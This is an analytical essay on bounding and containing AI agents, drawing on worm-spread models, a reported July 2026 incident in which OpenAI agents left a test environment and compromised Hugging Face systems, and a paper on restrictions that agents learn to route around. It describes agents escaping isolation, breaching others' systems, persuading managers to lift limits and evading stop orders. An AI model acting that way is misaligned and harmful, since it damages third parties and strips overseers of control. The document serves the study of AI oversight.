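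*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test from the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) in which GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards disabled, compromised a test network in all 12 runs. The network had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in.

Capabilities are also growing quickly, and a more capable model is more likely to find an action the list omits. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cybersecurity tasks leading models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year.

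The best reply is to limit effects, as the bank's daily limit does, instead of listing every method. The analyst then only has to show that nothing can get around the limit, which is easier when the component that enforces it is small and does one thing. The evidence from the test network casts doubt on whether a large network of ordinary software could serve as such a component, even after a careful design review.

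### How fast influence spreads

The growth bound needs a Lipschitz constant, so it is of little use on a network, where software can jump from one state to another. Counting the links between nodes does not help much either, because almost any machine on the internet can send a message to any other. A graph of possible contacts therefore joins nearly every pair of nodes, and the over-approximation covers almost the whole network after one step. The number of messages each copy of the agent can send, multiplied by the number of copies, still limits the spread.

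The Slammer worm, which spread across the internet on January 25, 2003, shows how quickly copies can multiply. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. The worm infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Many sites began to block it within an hour, which reduced the traffic but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could.

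Slammer was still far slower than a worst-case analysis would allow. Only about one internet address in 57,000 belonged to one of the 75,000 vulnerable machines. Each infected machine probed random addresses, about 4,000 a second on average, so nearly all the probes failed. A worst-case analysis has to assume that every probe succeeds, so that one machine could infect all 75,000 by itself in 19 seconds. An agent that already knew which machines were vulnerable would come much closer to that figure than Slammer did.

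In the same year, Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, studied how quickly defenders would have to react to contain a worm. In their model, the infected share of the vulnerable machines, i, follows

di/dt = β·i·(1 − i), with β = r·N / 2³²

Here r is the number of probes each infected machine sends per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³² is the number of possible addresses. While i is small, it grows exponentially, and β plays the same role as L in the growth bound.

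The simulations had 360,000 vulnerable machines, as in the Code Red outbreak of 2001. One defence, content filtering, blocks every message that matches the worm. The table shows how soon filtering has to start, assuming every machine takes part. The doubling times follow from the formula.

| Probes per second from each infected machine | Initial doubling time | Reaction time needed |
|---|---|---|
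| 10 (Code Red) | 14 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 | 83 seconds | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | 8 seconds | 2 minutes |

Reacting to Code Red within two hours limits infections to 1% of the vulnerable machines over 24 hours. For the worm that sends 100 probes a second, reacting within 18 minutes limits infections to 10%. The fastest worm doubles about as quickly as Slammer did. Blocking only the machines already known to carry the worm requires a faster reaction, within 20 minutes for Code Red and three minutes at 100 probes a second.

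In the model, the 100 largest internet providers cover 99.7% of the paths between networks. If they all filter the worm, one that sends 100 probes a second still infects at least 18% of the vulnerable machines, however quickly the providers react, because it spreads along the remaining 0.3% of paths. An overseer of AI agents has the same problem if a few copies run on machines that a stop order does not reach.

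Slowing each machine by halving r doubles the time defenders have to react. But Moore and colleagues point out that the worm still grows exponentially if every machine limits its rate of new connections. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) treats a worm as a branching process, in which each infected machine infects a random number of others, and derives a better strategy that automatically stops the worm at an early stage.

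An outbreak modeled as a branching process dies out if each infected machine infects fewer than one other on average. About one address in 12,000 was vulnerable to Code Red. If software limited every machine to 10,000 new contacts in total, an infected machine would infect 0.84 others on average, and an outbreak that began with one machine would reach about six before it died out, without anyone having to intervene.

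That limit works only against a worm that searches at random. If the attacker starts with a list of vulnerable machines, almost every contact can succeed, and the worm can spread even if each machine is limited to two contacts. The same arithmetic applies to agents that start other agents. If each starts more than one on average, their number can keep growing until something stops it, such as a budget that all of them share. A company can enforce a shared budget for agents on its own computers, but not for copies that run elsewhere.

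### How long the response took in July 2026

The targets OpenAI published in August 2026 for detecting a problem, deciding what to do and halting a model add up to about an hour. The company had taken much longer a month earlier, when its agents left a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

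| Date in July | Event | Days since the agents reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Agents first reach the public internet | 0 |
| 11 to 13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems | 3 to 5 |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 8 |
| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate | 11 |
| 20 | OpenAI finds the link to Hugging Face and begins containment | 12 |
| 29 | OpenAI shuts down the last related version of the model | 21 |

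Hugging Face's own timeline, as reported in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), is more precise about its side of the incident. The first action came at 02:28 UTC on July 9 (the evening of July 8 in California) and the last at 14:14 UTC on July 13. The intrusion lasted about four and a half days and involved roughly 17,600 actions, most of them on a single day.

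The programmer Simon Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the agents gained administrator control of several clusters (groups of linked servers) in under 13 hours. If losing control of those clusters counts as failure, the intervention window at the start was less than 13 hours. The intrusion lasted more than eight times as long.

Accounts differ on when Hugging Face detected the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which suggests July 13. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests July 11. Detection took at least two days on either account, and stopping the attack took another two on the second. Hugging Face has since improved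 its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes.

A quick alert is not enough if the person who receives it lets the agent continue. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in an earlier run of the same evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The company now acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

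Detection can also take far longer than it did in July. Raftari recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed an incident from January. The company's first review of its past tests had missed the incident because the review left out some sessions.

An overseer can set a maximum latency without detecting anything by making the agent's access expire. If every permission lapses after ten minutes unless someone renews it, an unwatched agent loses its access within ten minutes. This fails if people renew permissions out of habit, and it covers only the access that the overseer controls. OpenAI, for example, could halt its own model but could not on its own cancel its agents' access to Hugging Face.

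### Restrictions that still operate but no longer work

In the bank example, freezing the account protects the company's money only if the agent has no other way to spend it. If the purchasing team later gives the agent a credit card, the agent can keep spending while the account is frozen.

Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, call such a restriction "operable but ineffective". In their example, a group of agents runs a delivery service. Planners issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles, and repair agents keep communications working. At first every delivery needs a new route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes into it.

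The agents then learn to work faster. Checkers keep verified routes for reuse, and repair agents learn to restore failed connections. The next time the supervisor closes a region, a checker passes an old route to a dispatcher through a repaired connection, and the vehicle leaves. No agent has exceeded its permissions, and deliveries have become more efficient, so routine checks would not have shown that the supervisor had lost control.

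Repair agents can also undo a restriction during normal operation. If the supervisor cuts a connection to stop deliveries, a repair agent may detect only that the connection is broken and build a new one. Han and Boyle therefore suggest that repair agents propose changes and that a separate process, which the agents cannot alter, approve them.

They define an intervention as useful if it keeps the worst-case probability of the prohibited effect at or below ε and the service that continues at or above u. The system remains controllable as it grows only if at least one such intervention exists at every step. Shutting everything down always satisfies the first condition but fails the second for any u above zero. The requirement resembles a viability kernel, except that learning by the agents can remove interventions that used to work.

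In reply, Han and Boyle suggest moving control to a new mechanism before the old one stops working. In the delivery example, the supervisor could require a current authorisation for each vehicle that enters a region. Old routes would then be harmless, because knowing a route would no longer be enough to use it. They acknowledge that it is difficult to tell when the old restriction is about to fail. They propose recording what each restriction depends on and retesting the restriction whenever one of those things changes.

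A restriction may also work when nobody can prove that it does. Suppose a dispatcher passes its authority to another agent and the software does not log the transfer. Every vehicle may still go through the authorisation check, but the supervisor cannot rule out that the other agent has a way around it. A certificate would not be justified, even if the restriction never failed.

The paper proposes a research programme and reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence on how often restrictions fail in this way. It also leaves open what to do when agents belong to several organisations, so no single administrator controls every copy.

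### Harms that build up or work through people

In the delivery example, a series of permitted steps leads to a prohibited result. Reachability analysis can detect this because it covers sequences of actions, not just individual ones. It will detect the danger if F contains every state with a vehicle in the closed region and the model includes old routes and repaired connections. The analysis has more trouble with harms that depend on what people decide or that nobody can measure.

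Suppose an agent can send emails, and a manager can raise the agent's payment limit. In a worst-case model, the agent can persuade the manager, so the limit doesn't bound its spending. Assuming that the manager never gives in is too optimistic. The analyst could instead estimate the probability that the manager gives in, but figures from earlier agents may not apply to a more persuasive one.

A message that convinces one manager is likely to convince another, so requiring two to agree helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. In that case, if each wrongly agreed 5% of the time, both would do so only 0.25% of the time. A fixed limit that no one at the company can raise on the same day would be safer, since the agent would have nobody to persuade.

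Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a slower kind of harm. People could gradually delegate so much to AI, and depend on it so heavily, that they lose control of their institutions without any single decisive event. The analysis is conceptual and does not estimate how likely this is. They also note that delegation alone does not mean a loss of control, because people may keep the ability to change the arrangement.

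The model can still include some gradual harms. Suppose a company has 40 employees who can do an agent's work by hand, and needs 15 of them to keep operating when the agent is off. If one leaves each month and the company hires no replacements, only 14 remain after 26 months, and stopping the agent has become harmful even though the agent has done nothing wrong.

An analyst can add the number of trained employees to the state and treat any number below 15 as a failure. If it takes six months to train replacements, the company has to start by month 19, when 21 employees are left. The analyst can calculate this intervention window because trained employees can be counted. Nobody has a comparable measure of how an agent's messages change what people believe, so an analyst can't say where F begins for that kind of harm.

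### The dispute over explicit world models

Many of these objections are about whether anyone can build a good enough model of the agent's environment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should try. Its approach has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. In reachability analysis, these correspond to the dynamics, the failure set and the computation of the kernel.

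They argue that testing cannot give the assurance that powerful AI systems will need. With an explicit model, other experts can also inspect the assumptions and find mistakes.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that a proof applies to symbols and guarantees something about the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. Dickson argues that the most worrying threats involve systems, such as human biology, that are too complex to model and whose starting conditions nobody can measure precisely enough. Dickson also doubts that AI will solve these problems before it becomes dangerous.

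The history of verified software supports both positions. In 2009, researchers proved that about 8,700 lines of code at the core of the seL4 operating system do what their specification requires. The proof ruled out whole classes of programming errors, but it assumed that the hardware worked correctly. In 2014, other researchers showed that reading some memory chips very rapidly could change data stored nearby, which a proof about code alone could not have ruled out.

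Dickson's objection about starting conditions is weaker against reachability analysis, which can start from a set of states. The set must contain the true state, but the analyst does not need to know which one it is. Starting from a set makes the reachable set larger, and it may soon include failures if small differences grow quickly. The objection is also less serious for a company's own software than for biology, because the company can read the data stored on its computers, but the objection still applies to computers that belong to someone else.

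AI systems have become much better since 2024 at writing proofs that a computer can check, which weakens Dickson's doubt about whether AI will help. But this mainly makes the verifier easier to build. It does not show whether the model of the environment leaves out a connection, a copy of the agent or a person the agent could persuade.

Later work relies less on having one correct model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that weights many possible models by the evidence, then uses a cautious model from those still plausible to bound the probability that an action causes harm. The true model has to be among the candidates, so the method does not protect against a route to harm that none of them contains.

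Baheri and Wei's certificate depends on a small, explicit world model of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. The certificate gave correct bounds in environments that Baheri and Wei built themselves, but no comparable result exists for an agent with open access to the internet, and Dickson's criticism is still convincing in that case.

### Deployments that stay closed

The objections are much weaker when one organisation owns every system the agent can affect, the agent can act only through a few channels with fixed limits, a stop order cuts all of those channels, and instruments can measure the harm.

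Industrial control can meet these conditions. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of ways to use language models in networked machinery, Du and Chan (2026) recommend using the model as a slow supervisor that changes targets and limits every few seconds or minutes. A fast conventional controller, which engineers can analyse with established methods, keeps the machine stable between changes.

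Suppose a language model sets the target temperature of a chemical tank that must stay below 90 °C. The software accepts only targets from 60 to 80 °C. When the target rises, the temperature overshoots it by a quarter of the increase before settling. The largest increase is 20 degrees, so the tank never gets hotter than 85 °C, whatever targets the model sets.

This holds only if the tank has time to settle before the next change, since several overshoots in a row could add up. The language model's response time may leave a long enough gap today, but a faster model could shorten it. The software should therefore enforce a minimum time between changes.

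Du and Chan also outline a more general argument that the system should stay close to its intended behaviour if the fast controller can tolerate disturbances and the language model's errors are limited. They call this "a design template, not a theorem", because the conditions must be proved for each application. Their limit on the model's errors is a probability, which is unreliable for an agent under attack. The tank example needs no such limit, because every target the software accepts is safe.

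Researchers found that systems which give language models more capability often have weaker formal assurances. A company may face the same trade-off when it makes a closed deployment more useful. If the language model that sets the tank's target temperature gets internet access to look up chemical data, the temperature guarantee still holds as long as the model can affect the tank only by setting that target. But the model can now also affect other people's systems, which the guarantee does not cover.

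A prepaid account can also be closed in this sense if the only harm that matters is losing the money in it. A copy of a database on an isolated computer can be closed too, until someone transfers the agent's changes to the real database. But an environment meant to be isolated may not be. OpenAI intended its July tests to be cut off from the internet, and the agents reached it anyway. Before relying on a certificate, an organisation has to check every connection, including those it added for convenience, such as software updates and backups.
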